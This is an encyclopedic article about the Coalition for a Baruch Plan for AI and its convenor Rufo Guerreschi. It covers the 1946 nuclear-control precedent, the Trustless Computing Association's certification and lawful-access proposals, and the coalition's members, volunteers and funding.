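# The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI: its founding, convenors and history

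## What is the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, and what does it ask for?

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI (CBPAI) is a small non-profit campaign group that wants governments to bring the most powerful forms of artificial intelligence under a binding global treaty. It is named after the Baruch Plan, the proposal the United States made to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority. Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and former technology executive who works between Rome and Zurich, leads the coalition. He convened it in 2024 through the Trustless Computing Association (TCA), a Swiss non-profit he had founded ten years earlier.

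The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is tiny relative to its aim. On its fundraising page of late 2026, it reports one full-time executive director, a part-time chief operating officer, no office, costs of about $7,500 a month and ten member organisations. The wording of its mission has changed. In *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*, Guerreschi promised "a new, bold, global federal intergovernmental organization for Artificial Intelligence". By late 2026 the coalition wanted the United States and China to co-lead "a bold, binding treaty before superintelligence arrives". Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

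### The plan of 1946

American officials began discussing policy on the atomic bomb before they had used it. Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, dates the start to May 1945, when Secretary of War Henry Stimson led a committee on the subject. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow that the United Nations should set up an Atomic Energy Commission. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets insisted even then that the commission answer to the Security Council, where they held a veto.

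Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that worked out the American position. His consultants, under David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, followed the lead of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, they proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over most major areas of atomic energy. The Authority would rely less on inspectors than on owning the mines and plants needed to make a bomb. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that this was plausible at the time because experts still believed uranium ore was rare. The consultants deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

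Bernard Baruch, the 75-year-old presidential adviser whom Harry Truman chose as negotiator, kept most of this and added punishment for violations. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the commission, Baruch (1946) asked for an authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, license and inspect the rest, and hold the sole right to research atomic explosives. He wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge, since only an authority at the front of the field could recognise misuse. Its monopoly would also simplify inspection, because finding a dangerous plant run by anyone else would prove a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the system of control was working. On punishment, Baruch said that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

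Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order: first a convention banning the production, possession and use of nuclear weapons, then measures to enforce it. He also refused to give up the veto. Neither side moved in the next six months. On 31 December 1946 the commission voted on a report that contained Baruch's proposals. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* gives the result as ten in favour, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto blocked its adoption. According to Wu, the talks were acknowledged to be at a stalemate in May 1948 and were suspended in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had exploded its own bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, regulates and inspects but never received the ownership powers Baruch wanted.

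### Guerreschi's reading of the history

Guerreschi based his case on a loose account of these events. In *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, Guerreschi (2024) described an authority under a council of eleven states, five permanent and six elected, none with a veto. Baruch mentioned no such council in his speech. He left the Authority's charter to be negotiated and asked to lift the veto only for punishing violations. The commission that debated his plan had twelve members, but it was a negotiating body, not the future Authority's board. Guerreschi also said the Authority would eventually control biological and chemical weapons, whereas Baruch only hoped that success in controlling atomic energy would open the way to dealing with them.

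Guerreschi was less accurate about why the Baruch Plan failed. He told his audience that it could not get past the veto of "each of the 5" permanent members of the Security Council, but four of the five (the United States, Britain, France and China) had voted for it. He was more careful in a longer essay, the Trustless Computing Association's *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, where he blamed the need for unanimity among the five.

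The distinction matters because Guerreschi sees the veto as the problem and majority voting as the solution. Baruch had a large majority but lacked the consent of the Soviet Union, the one rival already racing to build a bomb, and it is hard to see which voting rule would have secured it. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945, and the Wilson Center quotes Gromyko's judgement, four decades later, that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

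Guerreschi also said that by 1951 both countries were making bombs 3,000 times as destructive as Hiroshima's, and he compared that growth to the yearly growth of AI. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons of TNT, so a bomb 3,000 times as powerful would yield 45 megatons. Nobody tested one that large until the Soviet Union did in October 1961, a decade later than he said. The largest American test of 1951 was roughly fifteen times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. His underlying point, that scientists in 1946 correctly foresaw far bigger bombs, doesn't depend on that figure.

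His case does have some historical support. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe found in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), their review of the years 1944 to 1951, that radical schemes for international control can win broad backing. They also concluded, in Summerscales's summary, that nations put their own security ahead of cooperation.

Other people had made the same comparison, some before Guerreschi's keynote. Guerreschi lists five in a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity. By his account, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a Baruch Plan for AI in *The Economist* in May 2023, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, did so in a podcast that December. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reportedly called the plan "an important avenue to explore" in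 July 2024. Guerreschi says only that Ian Hogarth of Britain's AI Safety Institute and the philosopher Nick Bostrom referred to it as a model. He states that none of the five belongs to the coalition. He also calls their agreement a "consensus", which is too strong for two podcast remarks, a press report and two passing references.

### Three agencies

TCA developed an AI version before the coalition existed, in a programme called the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative. In October 2023, Guerreschi sketched three separate intergovernmental organisations in Trustless Computing Association's *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (2023). The fullest statement, Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, proposes making them three agencies of a single federal body, which would leave each decision to the most local level that could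 handle it.

An AI Safety Agency would set global standards and enforce a worldwide ban on dangerous AI, from research through training to deployment. This is the part closest to Baruch's inspectors and penalties, but also the vaguest, since the statement contains no threshold at which AI becomes dangerous. In a separate proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also want a coalition led by the United States and China, but theirs would restrict the scale of AI training, which can be measured, and they make verification a key part of the agreement.

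A Global Public Benefit AI Lab would build the most capable AI that humans can still control. TCA described it as a joint venture of states and suitable companies, worth more than $15 billion, that would pay dividends to member states and directly to their citizens. Most of the money would come from project finance, backed by advance licences and orders from the participants. Guerreschi later raised the figure to several hundred billion dollars in a grant application, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*.

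The Lab has a precedent in Baruch's proposed authority, which was also meant to lead its field. But Baruch's authority would have had a monopoly on research into explosives, whereas TCA hoped for "leadership or co-leadership" alongside other laboratories. The Lab would therefore compete with the leading AI companies while its sister agency decided what those companies may build.

An IT Security Agency would develop and certify the equipment that the rest of the plan depends on: control systems for advanced AI, confidential channels for diplomats, and critical infrastructure such as social media. The idea grew out of the certification body for trustworthy IT that the Trustless Computing Association (TCA) had promoted for years. The reasoning is that states will not accept a verdict about cheating if they suspect a rival has tampered with the computers that produced it. TCA blames the failure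 of many nuclear treaties partly on the lack of an indisputable way to establish breaches.

### An assembly on the American model

TCA looked to the 1780s, rather than 1946, for a way to reach such a treaty. Since 1781 the thirteen American states had been loosely united under the Articles of Confederation, which they could amend only if every state agreed. In 1786 delegates from five states met at Annapolis, found the union inadequate and called for a general convention. The convention met in Philadelphia in 1787 and made decisions by majority vote, with one vote for each state delegation. The delegates wrote a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had ratified it. All thirteen had done so by 1790, and the last was Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates to Philadelphia.

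The analogy is strongest here, because the framers faced a rule of unanimity and got around it, as Guerreschi wants to do with the veto. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had praised the convention as a "platonic ideal" for AI, and TCA cites him often. Lepore recalls in *How We the People Lost Control of Our Lives* that Altman was reading James Madison's notes on the convention in 2016 and talked of letting much of the world elect a governance board, which was never created.

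*Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention…*, by Guerreschi and Savio, sets out how the same steps would work worldwide. About seven diverse states would begin, as the five did at Annapolis, by agreeing on a mandate for a constituent assembly and on rules for electing it. They would then recruit dozens more states. Delegates to the assembly would meet for a limited time to draft a founding charter, deciding by majority. TCA planned a two-month assembly in Geneva in 2025. The charter would become binding once 65 per cent of the participating states had ratified it, slightly below the American threshold of nine out of thirteen.

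Votes in the assembly would depend mainly on population and gross domestic product (GDP). Trustless Computing Association's *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* justifies this by citing the vast differences in power between states and the three billion people who cannot read or have no internet access. The assembly would have to commit the participating states to near-universal literacy and connectivity by a set date, and the weight of GDP would fall to zero as they approached that goal. Citizens would directly elect a fifth of the delegates, and a random draw would pick another twentieth. This differs greatly from the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia, where Delaware's vote counted for as much as Virginia's. Trustless Computing Association nonetheless asks how the United States could oppose an initiative that copies its own founding process "verbatim".

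Under a special rule, either China or the United States could apply at any stage, but its membership would remain suspended until the other joined too. TCA wanted a meeting point for the two camps, and a body that included only one would soon have looked like that camp's instrument. But the rule also lets each superpower keep the other out by staying away, which brings back a kind of veto. Guerreschi accepted in his keynote that the safety goals need nearly all of the most powerful nations to take part. Until they joined, the Lab was supposed to hold the smaller members together, with temporary economic and political privileges for the first seven states and the AI companies that joined early.

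### Is the American precedent any good?

The American states of 1787 already belonged to one country, or something close to it. They had fought a war on the same side and shared a congress. An essayist in The Market for Ideas notes that a "perpetual union" was in operation by 1781 and that the Constitution improved on it without creating an entirely new system. Just after the Second World War, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made a broader version of this objection to advocates of world government. As Lovin relates in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, Niebuhr held that communities have "a long history of organic cohesion" before they remake themselves by agreement, and that American constitutional history feeds the illusion that the whole world could do the same. Rival nuclear powers have no such history. A superpower could also stay out of a union for longer than Rhode Island, which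 was too small to hold out for long.

Trustless Computing Association's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024) describes the founding states as having "widely opposing political and religious views", which implies that deep disagreement need not prevent a union. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, which concerns the lack of any prior union and the presence of rival arsenals. Guerreschi made a better argument in the keynote, where he said that the approval of the great powers should be the end of the process and not its starting point. He pointed to the International Criminal Court, which a coalition of campaigners and small states such as Trinidad and Tobago brought about. The court is a fair example of what small states can start, but neither the United States nor China has joined it, and a ban on dangerous AI without those two would miss most of the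 AI it is meant to stop.

There is also doubt about whether the fear that drove the diplomacy of 1946 exists today. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists as one limit of the comparison the lack of any international consensus on AI's risks to match the reaction to Hiroshima. The blogger behind Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suspects that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. TCA based its own hopes on AI being harder to contain, which would force wide cooperation, and on the abundance AI could bring, which would give states less reason to hoard AI.

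In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Guerreschi (2025) kept the assembly but adapted it for "geopolitical realism", giving China, the United States and other powerful states more say. He still warned against leaving the treaty to China and the United States, but by the end of the year he was campaigning for them to lead it.

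## What did the Trustless Computing Association do before the coalition?

Guerreschi wanted a global constituent assembly long before he worked on AI. According to the Trustless Computing Association's *Our Journey*, he met Troy Davis in 2000 and spent six months in New York as his deputy at the small World Citizen Foundation. Davis's father, Garry, had interrupted the UN General Assembly in Paris in 1948 to call for such an assembly. Guerreschi told Galoppini in *Italian Open Source Evangelists* that at the foundation in early 2001 he discovered free software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. He was applying for grants to build tools that would let citizens organise an assembly themselves, and he concluded that proprietary software would make the process less democratic.

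After a year at 4thPass, a mobile software company in Seattle, Guerreschi founded Participatory Technologies in 2004. According to his Trustless Computing Association biography, the company supplied online democracy tools to political organisations on three continents. He told Galoppini that he had chosen a company over a charity partly because donors would have gained indirect control over the tools. In 2007 he moved to the Telematics Freedom Foundation. Under its statute, the users of its participation platform would take control of the organisation once they numbered 10,000. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, has only a stub entry on the foundation.

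The foundation's main project was a guarded server room called the CivicRoom. People who use a program over the internet cannot tell whether the provider's server is really running the code, even if the provider publishes it. Guerreschi proposed that five citizens, acting like a jury, watch over the room. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed how widely US agencies had compromised computer systems. Guerreschi concluded that guarding the server was not enough, because someone might already have tampered with the chips inside it.

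### Open Media Cluster

The Trustless Computing Association (TCA) gives several dates for its own beginning. Its *Governance* traces it to an Italian association founded in 2013 as Open Media Cluster, which moved its seat to Geneva in 2021. TCA's *Main Publications and Research Documents* dates the name change to 2018. On Eventbrite, TCA says it has gathered partners since 2014, and its *About Us* puts its inception in 2015.

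The 2013 date is the most specific because it refers to the founding of a legal entity. The later years probably mark the start of work on trustworthy IT. Open Media Cluster was an earlier name for TCA, not a separate partner.

### A server room with witnesses

Guerreschi adopted the term "trustless computing" in October 2015. Guerreschi (2015) defined it in *Why we renamed our "User Verifiable Social Telematics" into "Trustless Computing"* as "computing that does not require unverified trust in any person, entity or technology". He meant it as the opposite of Trusted Computing, an industry approach in which manufacturers vouch in advance for certain parts of a computer. He compared it to a well-run election, where voters rely on a procedure they can check rather than on the officials' honesty.

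The Trustless Computing Association's *Trustless Computing Paradigms* (2024) requires providers to physically disable remote administration, so anyone who wants to reach the machines has to go to the server room. The door opens only if at least five randomly chosen local citizens are present and approve, along with a lawyer and two system administrators. The citizens may record everything and ask for a copy of the code before and after each visit. If someone attempts an extreme abuse, a qualified majority of the citizens can destroy the data in the room, while copies survive in other countries.

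The Trustless Computing Association's *TCCB Cloud* adds that fifteen citizens would receive training every three months. When someone needed access, ten of them would get a call, and the process would begin once five had arrived. Each provider would need rooms in four countries (three in the *Paradigms*) that did not all belong to the same military or intelligence alliance. It would divide the encryption keys among the rooms using secret sharing, which makes the pieces useless until enough of them are combined. A government that forced its way into one room would therefore get only part of what it needed.

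Five citizens can confirm who entered a room and what papers they brought, but they can't tell whether a chip or a long program hides a flaw. To address this, TCA demanded very simple systems, designs open to public inspection and intense expert review. It also wanted five more witnesses at the chip factory during the critical steps. Citizens would still have to rely heavily on the experts, so TCA's claim that "moderately educated and informed citizens" could judge the whole system is plausible for the procedure but not for the hardware.

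TCA also allowed an exception for communications among senior officials, which is hard to reconcile with the principle. A host state could replace the random citizens with people of its own choosing, even five members of a ruling royal family.

### The certification body

The Trustless Computing Certification Body (TCCB) would turn these principles into detailed standards and certify the products that met them, from chip design to server room operation. The Trustless Computing Association's (TCA) *Trustless Computing Certification Body* (2024) names two systems, Seevik Net for confidential communication among diplomats, ministers and journalists, and Seevik Controls for advanced AI and other critical systems. TCA later placed both under its proposed IT Security Agency.

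TCA considered security more a problem of governance than of technology, and it planned the body's governance in detail. An assembly of 75 to 85 members would make its decisions. States and intergovernmental organisations would hold 30 per cent of the power, randomly chosen citizens 15 per cent and former parliamentarians another 15 per cent. Scientific advisers, user groups and technology suppliers would hold most of the rest, although the shares TCA lists add up to only 95 per cent.

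The founding partners would pay an average of CHF 2 million each. TCA welcomed applications from the United States, China and Israel, which it regarded as the superpowers of cyberspace, but to keep the body neutral it would suspend them until all three countries had applied. Once admitted, the three would have 50 per cent more voting power than comparable countries for the first two years, which TCA described as a "realpolitik" compromise. TCA later applied the same suspension rule to the United States and China in its plan for AI.

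### Privacy and lawful access

Every certified service would also have to provide lawful access, which lets the authorities see private communications under a legal procedure. The server rooms would hold users' keys for this purpose and to help users who lost their passwords. If the local government asked for data, the citizens in the room would check that the court order was genuine and not blatantly unconstitutional, but would not weigh the evidence behind it. Foreign requests would go to a board of fifteen experts in international law, civil rights and public security.

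Security experts have long objected to any built-in access, because a thief, a spy or a future government can also use an entrance made for the police. "Keys Under Doormats", a 2015 paper that the Internet Society quotes, warned that criminals and hostile states would use the same openings against the people the police are trying to protect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, takes the same view of current European plans. It holds that no technical method of access to end-to-end encrypted messages preserves security, and it joined more than 80 organisations, companies and experts in a letter of protest to the European Commission. In 2018, Guerreschi acknowledged in *Trustless Computing, Lawful Access and "backdoors"* that some European digital-rights groups believed he was creating a backdoor himself.

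He gave his fullest reply in the Trustless Computing Association's *Calls for lawful access mechanisms, the need for much better IT security* (2020). He conceded that nobody could safely impose access on ordinary phones and computers, and dismissed the Clipper Chip, a component for government access that the Clinton administration promoted in 1993, as badly conceived. But he argued that hidden access already exists because governments, unwilling to give up their power to investigate, secretly weaken chips, operating systems and standards, leaving weaknesses that criminals also exploit. He noted that some 130 countries used compromised encryption machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG for decades. He described the choice as "both or neither", arguing that users could have strong privacy and the police could have reliable evidence if the same witnesses and reviewers guarded both the system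 and an official means of access.

Guerreschi admitted that the entrance would add some risk, but he expected the total risk to be far below that of any device on sale. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the experts would compare his device with the same device without the stored keys, which by his own admission would be safer. His reason for rejecting that option is mainly political. *Case for a Trustless Computing Certification Body* (Guerreschi and Dhawan, 2018) proposes that providers offer access partly to "stave off" a ban on their services. They may have been right about the danger of a ban, but a state that gained a slow, supervised entrance would still have reasons to want one it could use quickly and in secret.

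Guerreschi also exaggerated how insecure existing devices were. In *We need to reconcile civic freedom with legitimate access to data*, an essay in the Geneva newspaper Le Temps, he said that a teenager could easily hack any of the 1.5 billion phones made each year. But an October 2020 appeal had prompted the essay, in which the United States, Britain, India and other governments asked the industry for access. They would hardly have needed to ask if phones were that easy to hack. He argued more convincingly that courts distrust evidence from a phone that several other parties may also have hacked.

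### Conferences and a start-up

TCA's best-documented work is its conference series, Free and Safe in Cyberspace. EIT Digital, a European innovation organisation, confirms that it ran the Brussels event of 24–25 September 2015 with Open Media Cluster. The speakers included Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, and Michael Sieber of the European Defence Agency. Guerreschi moderated a panel that included the security expert Bruce Schneier, according to Schneier on Security's *Panel at Free and Safe in Cyberspace 2015*. Two cryptographers, Yvo Desmedt and Jovan Golic, presented ways to provide lawful access through secret sharing and independent third parties. Guerreschi's idea therefore had some expert support, though Golic later became one of TCA's advisers.

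TCA says it had held eleven editions of its conference by spring 2023, with over 120 speakers, in cities including Brussels, New York, Berlin, Geneva and Zurich. Outside sources confirm only some of them. *Free and Safe in Cyberspace*, a listing by the Dutch security network Security Delta, announced another Brussels meeting for September 2016. Le Temps interviewed Guerreschi shortly before the eighth edition in 2021, which it described as an online conference.

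TCA launched the certification body in Geneva at that eighth edition. It had written a statute and settled its principles but had yet to sign up the founding states, and in October 2024 it still described the body as a proposal. At that time, TCA reported a proof-of-concept device and a partly designed supply chain, but did not mention a certified product.

The device came from TRUSTLESS.AI, a start-up that TCA intended the certification body to own eventually. TCA usually dates the company to 2019, but its *New headquarters in Luxembourg* describes TCA as having already spun the company off by early 2017. TRUSTLESS.AI was developing the Seevik Pod, a computer two millimetres thick that people would carry in a leather wallet or in the back of a phone. The company reported on Startup.Network that it had built a working proof of concept with three prospective clients in Geneva and completed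 start-up programmes in Berlin, Geneva and Virginia.

In his 2020 investor presentation, *Unimagined Freedom and Peace of Mind for your Private Digital Life*, Guerreschi reported raising CHF 130,000 in addition to CHF 300,000 from the founders and team. He forecast 10,000 devices on sale by September 2022 and two million by September 2023, the month TRUSTLESS.AI closed.

The question at the 2015 conference was how ordinary citizens could get affordable, secure devices. Five years later, Guerreschi planned to sell first to wealthy clients of private banks, at CHF 500 to 3,000 a year plus apps, with the richest subsidising everyone else.

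### Bids, plans and interested states

The Trustless Computing Association's (TCA's) *Partners* lists the German AI research centre DFKI, the cryptography group at KU Leuven, and Italian and Austrian agencies that certify secure IT. They joined research projects that TCA designed in 2015 and 2016 and for which it sought EU money. This suggests that serious institutions were willing to be named in a bid, but TCA mentions no EU grant that followed.

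In the spring of 2017 TCA expected to move to Luxembourg and close a €200,000 investment round there within two weeks. By May 2018 it was moving its offices to Berlin, and later that year it decided on Switzerland.

TCA's claims about state interest are the hardest to check, because it kept most of the names confidential. *Our Journey* counts "over 15" states that took part in TCA's events or discussions or expressed interest. On its 2024 page about the certification body, TCA describes nine states and three intergovernmental organisations as "interested to join". These figures measure different things, since a state could be included in the first just by sending an official to a workshop.

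The Trustless Computing Association's *Traction with nation states* lists several countries that TCA had contact with, and describes "very extensive engagements" with Germany and Italy. Some of these contacts were with state-backed investors or security firms, and others were with former officials. TCA does not name any state that paid the founding fee.

### The turn to AI

In March 2023 TCA moved Seevik Controls ahead of Seevik Net, so that its first customers would be people who needed to control AI rather than diplomats who needed to talk in private. TCA said that states had been reluctant to face up to their lack of secure communications, which it called the "ostrich effect", and that rapid progress in AI had created demand for control systems that rival countries could trust. The first reason implies that Seevik Net had not found enough buyers. TCA's interest in AI dated back to at least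 2016, when the conference programme included the questions of how strict IT standards might improve long-term AI safety and what treaties could put them into effect.

TCA then made the certification body one of three proposed agencies under the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative. The *Paradigms* dates this step to March 2023, but *About Us* dates it to June. TCA most likely changed its plans in March and announced the change in June. TCA says it presented the initiative on 28 June in Geneva, at an event of the Community of Democracies, an intergovernmental group. On 18 October it published a call for an assembly to found the new agencies. With this call, Guerreschi returned to the cause he had taken up in New York.

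He planned to gather the first states at a summit in Geneva on 12–13 June 2024. On 3 April he announced in the Trustless Computing Association's *Time to face defeat, renew and regroup, to come back stronger* that he was postponing it indefinitely because too few states had committed. He wrote that seven states and three of the top five American AI laboratories had shown some interest, but only one small state, which he did not name, had agreed to take part in the summit or join the initiative.

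Guerreschi was the only person working full time, and he and his part-time advisers were all unpaid. He decided that he needed a new strategy, serious funding and a paid team before trying again. He also decided he needed fewer advisers, but ones who would speak up for the plan in public. He remained convinced that once a few states had joined, the others would follow easily, as each was powerless on its own. The past year offered little support for this, because being powerless alone had not persuaded the other six. Money was not obviously the main obstacle either, since states had already hesitated over secure communications, which would have demanded much less of them than a new world authority for AI. Guerreschi nevertheless kept both the assembly and the three agencies, and issued a new open call on 23 April.

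## How was the coalition founded, who belongs to it and who pays for it?

The coalition began as the Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative. Guerreschi launched it and published a new open call on 23 April 2024, three weeks after postponing his Geneva summit for lack of committed states. He wrote in *Launch of the Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* that its main goal was to attract a critical mass of states that would design and start the treaty process.

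In the call, the Trustless Computing Association (TCA) argued that the leaders of nearly all states already understood how powerless they were in the face of AI. It believed they had the political will but lacked a better way of making treaties. The summit's postponement suggested that political will was lacking.

Forty people and no organisations are listed as signatories of the call, which closed on 1 July. The signatories include Richard Falk, an emeritus professor at Princeton; Elisabetta Trenta, a former Italian defence minister; and Kay Firth-Butterfield, a former head of AI at the World Economic Forum. Some of the others already had ties to TCA. Marco Landi, a former president of Apple Computers, sat on its advisory board, and Guerreschi and his colleague Marta Jastrzębska also signed.

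### A meeting beside the G7

On 12 June 2024 the Trustless Computing Association (TCA) held a two-hour "pre-summit" in Manduria, in southern Italy, with some speakers taking part online. The venue was also hosting a side event of the G7 summit. According to TCA's *Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (2024), the panels were to consider whether a constituent assembly might be a better way to make an AI treaty and whether the Baruch Plan should be the main inspiration for its mandate.

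TCA listed thirteen panellists, two of whom had to cancel at the last minute. The others included Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, and Muhammadou Kah, the Gambian ambassador to the UN in Geneva. Patrick Roberts, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, had advised the US State Department on nonproliferation. Four of the thirteen sat on TCA's advisory board.

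Two outside organisations confirm the plans for the event. London Futurists, a discussion group, advertised the livestream, and its chair, David Wood, moderated both panels. The Millennium Project announced in *Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (2024) that its director, Jerome Glenn, would speak. London Futurists expected the speakers to debate the initiative's strengths and weaknesses, so speaking on a panel did not imply endorsement.

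In his keynote, Guerreschi said that nobody had yet made a convincing case for a "Baruch Plan for AI". He published his own attempt two weeks later, on 26 June. He was responding to a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had just founded to build superintelligence safely. In the Trustless Computing Association's *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, he compared Sutskever's choice with Robert Oppenheimer's, who had turned from building the atomic bomb to proposing international control of it. He suggested that Sutskever and scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton should write an AI counterpart to the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

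The essay was less firmly opposed to superintelligence than its title suggests. Guerreschi wanted the proposed global laboratory to run a sizeable research programme on "safe and beneficial superintelligence", in case it had to build one before its competitors did. The laboratory would then have joined the race he was warning about. By early 2026 he had changed his position, writing that a treaty would be a good outcome only if it reliably prevented superintelligence.

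### Three starting dates

Guerreschi announced the coalition under its present name on 5 July 2024. He called it the "new primary vehicle" for the aims of the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative and wanted NGOs to join first and states later. In its list of partners, the Trustless Computing Association dates the launch to 1 July, the day the April call closed.

In an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI states that it announced itself in September 2024 and launched on "December 18th, 2025". The second year must be a slip for 2024, because the coalition calls Donald Trump president-elect in the same appeal, and he took office on 20 January 2025. Guerreschi also wrote on LessWrong on 30 January 2025 of "our launch last December 18th".

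Most of the disagreement over the launch date comes from using "launch" for different steps. In July TCA renamed its project but kept its core aims and methods. By the end of the year it had recruited more partners and written another open call and a 90-page case for the coalition, so it had something to show the public. The September date may be when the founding partners first announced the coalition together, but Guerreschi doesn't explain it. He now dates the coalition to July 2024.

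After the Geneva summit was postponed in April, the Trustless Computing Association (TCA) rescheduled it for November 2024 and counted 39 individuals and 13 organisations as confirmed speakers. On 5 June the TCA reported meetings with several interested states, especially African ones, and discussions with three of the top five AI laboratories. It also reported "formal interest" from the UN mission of a regional organisation with more than 30 member states. By the time of the Manifund appeal, the date had moved to spring 2025, but the summit does not seem to have taken place then either. In his later reports to donors, Guerreschi describes a tour of the United States, a long memo and a meeting in Washington, but no summit in Geneva.

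### The member organisations

The coalition had six founding partners, including TCA itself. The World Federalist Movement has campaigned for democratic world institutions since 1947 and convened the NGOs that pressed for the International Criminal Court. PauseAI, led by Joep Meindertsma, campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI. The European Center for Peace and Development is a teaching and research institution with ties to the UN's University for Peace.

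The remaining two were not yet NGOs, by TCA's own account. AItreaty.org was an initiative of Tolga Bilge, who had published an open letter calling for an AI treaty that hundreds of experts signed. The International Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (ICGAI), which lists Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among its advisers, had been active between 2018 and 2021. It was now dormant and could offer the coalition little beyond its name and the time of its co-leader Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who also sat on TCA's board.

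In *CBPAI*, a post to its volunteers, PauseAI confirms that it is a member of the coalition and asks for help setting up the organisation, its website and its social media accounts. It names two other members, Bilge and "Trustless.ai". Trustless.ai was Guerreschi's start-up, which had closed in 2023, so PauseAI presumably meant the association.

The World Federalist Movement's membership is less clear. In his early 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Guerreschi lists the movement's Transnational Working Group on AI as the member, but elsewhere in the post he refers to the movement as a whole. The backing of one working group is worth less than that of the whole movement. The working group does share the coalition's general aim. In a submission to the UN under the group's name, the World Federalist Movement asked for a global framework for governing AI "as a matter of urgency".

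The coalition reported in its first winter that it had grown from six NGOs to ten. It still reports ten in late 2026, nearly two years later. Guerreschi's 2026 post names only the five founding partners other than TCA. If TCA is one of the ten, the post leaves four members unnamed.

Membership involves little commitment. Under the April 2024 terms, members agreed with the text of the call and promised to promote the coalition as far as they were able, but they accepted no legal obligation and could leave at any time. Those terms applied to the first coalition, though PauseAI's appeal for volunteers suggests that the second began just as informally. Having ten members on such terms is evidence of some sympathy for the idea, but much weaker evidence of how many people or how much money the coalition can call on.

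### Guerreschi, the advisers and the volunteers

Guerreschi has called himself the coalition's convenor, coordinator, spokesperson, president and executive director at different times, but his role has hardly changed. He runs the coalition and works on it full time. TCA also listed Jastrzębska as a full-time volunteer on one of its 2024 web pages, but by the time of the Manifund appeal Guerreschi was the only one.

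In that appeal, the coalition published the hours and money given so far by all volunteers who had contributed at least twenty hours, including two who were anonymous.

| Contributor | Hours | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Rufo Guerreschi | 750 | $3,000 |
| Undisclosed | 300 | – |
| Felix De Simone | 220 | $600 |
| Joep Meindertsma | 130 | – |
| Wendell Wallach | 80 | – |
| Robert Whitfield | 60 | $600 |
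| Tolga Bilge | 60 | – |
| Undisclosed | 60 | – |
| Richard Pagett | 40 | – |
| David Wood | 40 | – |
| Mark Barwinski | 30 | – |
| Roberto Savio | 25 | – |
| Massimiliano Alessandri | 20 | – |

The hours add up to 1,815, and Guerreschi worked about two-fifths of them. Meindertsma, Wallach, Bilge and Whitfield, who chairs the World Federalist Movement's working group, worked 330 hours between them. This is the best evidence that founding partners did some of the work as well as lending their names. Negoslav Ostojić, the director of the European Center for Peace and Development, is not on the list.

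Later totals are hard to reconcile with this one. The coalition reported more than 1,500 volunteer hours in one update in early 2026, more than 2,100 in the next, and "some 2,000" that autumn. But Guerreschi still described himself as a full-time volunteer in early 2026, and a year of full-time work is well over 1,500 hours, so the later figures must leave out much of his time.

The number of supporters also depends on whom the coalition counts. In its first winter it had over 30 advisers, team members and volunteers. A year later it claimed more than 40 advisers, and within weeks "100+ members, advisors, and supporters". The last figure covers a much wider group, so it doesn't show that the number of advisers more than doubled.

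Guerreschi describes the advisers mainly by their present or former posts. They include a former chief cryptologist of the US National Security Agency, a former chief economist of the World Economic Forum and a fellow of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Another, described as the chair of a UN commission on science and technology, matches Kah, the Gambian ambassador, and the emeritus professor of international law at Princeton is presumably Falk, so the coalition seems to have inherited part of its network from TCA. The advisers bring relevant experience, but their past jobs do not mean that their former employers endorse the coalition.

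### From informal alliance to Italian non-profit

The coalition of April 2024 was not a legal entity, so TCA, which ran it, would have had to sign any contract. The present organisation is an Italian non-profit, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI ETS. ETS stands for *ente del Terzo settore*, the Italian legal category for charities and similar bodies.

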